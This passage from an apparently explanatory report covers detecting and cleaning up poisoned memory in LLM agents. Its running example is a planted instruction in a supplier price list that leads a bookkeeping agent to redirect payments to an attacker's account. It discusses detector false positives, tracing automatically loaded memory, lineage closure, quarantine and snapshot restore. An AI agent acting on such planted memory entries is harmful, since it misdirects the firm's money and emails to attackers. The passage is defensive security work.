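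These figures look good because the study compared successful attacks only with failed ones, not with ordinary work. The study then ran 4,160 harmless sessions on 13 models. The detector flagged 24.7% of the sessions where using memory was optional and 57.6% of those where the task required it. Even at the lower false-positive rate, if 1% of sessions were attacks and the detector caught 98% of them, only about 3.9% of the flagged sessions would be attacks.

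The pattern also appears when an attack fails. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved the planted instruction before sending an email in all 20 of their test runs, but neither sent the email to the attacker. The detector therefore identifies a pattern that these attacks need but that also occurs in harmless sessions and failed attacks.

An earlier version of the study recommended using the detector as a first filter, then checking whether the recipient was outside the company. The current version withdraws this advice. In tests where the legitimate task was to email a client, supplier or auditor, the two checks together still flagged 58 of 129 emails. The furniture maker emails its suppliers every day, so many of those messages would trigger false alarms.

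### Agents that load memory automatically

Tracing that relies on logged retrievals can miss memory that an agent loads at the start of a session. When OpenClaw searches its memory, the log records a tool call. HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt, so a log of its tool calls would show no retrieval, even if a poisoned note determined everything the agent did.

To investigate such an agent, the firm needs the software itself to record what it loads. The record should identify each entry and its version, since the agent may rewrite the entry later. According to the study, OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does, already has separate event types for retrieval and memory operations. The firm would also have to restrict access to these logs, because they can contain the same private information as the memory.

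Logging which notes an agent loads shows only which ones it could have used. If every session starts with the same 200 notes, the log will list all 200 before every payment. To find the note that influenced a payment, an investigator would still have to compare the notes with the payment or rerun the task without some of them.

Automatic loading also makes lineage less precise. If MemLineage gives every entry in the context a weight of 1, all the loaded notes become parents of anything the agent writes. One note from an outside document would then mark every new entry as external, and the gate might stop most payments. Loading notes from outside documents only when the agent searches for them would probably reduce both problems.

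### Finding everything derived from a bad source

Once the bookkeeper reports the missing payment, an audit like the one by Tan and colleagues could identify the harmful note. Provenance then lets the firm trace the note back to the price list and forward to any other entries based on it.

*Forget the Lineage* (2026), a paper on erasing data from agents' memories, uses the term "lineage closure" for the source and everything derived from it, directly or through other entries. Suppose the agent used the price list to write the note about bank details, included the note in Monday's summary, and used the summary to write a monthly profile of the supplier. The closure of the price list contains all four items.

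Without these links, a clean-up can easily miss traces of a memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a single item can leave them in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, learned lessons and memory shared with other agents. The firm would need to record lineage in all of these places.

The closure can also include too much. Monday's summary might cover forty invoices, only one of which involves the price list. Deleting the summary would lose its information about the other thirty-nine, so it would be better to rebuild it from the clean invoices.

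### Quarantine

Quarantining an entry keeps it for investigation but stops the agent from using it. Quarantine works well for the closure because the firm can act at once and decide later what to delete.

*memorywire* (2026) gives some evidence on how well provenance works for recovery. Its developers planted 30 hostile entries in a memory and compared seven ways of cleaning it up. They scored each one by

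score = *H*(*E*, *U*) × *R*

where *E* is the share of poison removed, *U* is the share of useful memory kept, and *R* measures how well the memory resists the poison coming back. *H* is the harmonic mean, 2*EU*/(*E* + *U*), which is low if either value is low. Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero.

Removing entries recorded as coming from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64. It eliminated four of the five kinds of poison, including dormant entries and harmful procedures. The fifth kind was a harmful instruction inside an otherwise useful entry from a trusted source. No automatic method removed it without also destroying the useful content, so the developers' tool quarantines such entries for a person to review. The same developers designed the tool and the benchmark, so an independent test might give a lower score.

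### Restoring an earlier state

If the poison has spread too far to remove entry by entry, the firm can restore an earlier snapshot. Agent Memory Guard supports this, but someone has to choose which snapshot to restore, because the latest one may already contain the false account number. The provenance record shows when the price list entered the system, so the firm should choose a snapshot from before then. It should also keep snapshots long enough to have one that old.

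Restoring an old snapshot also removes every genuine note written since. If the bookkeeper discovers the fraud ten working days after the agent saved the price list, and the agent saves 40 notes a day, the firm loses about 400 notes. With complete lineage, the firm could restore the snapshot and then add back the notes that don't descend from the price list. It would also have to remove the list from the document folder before restarting the agent.
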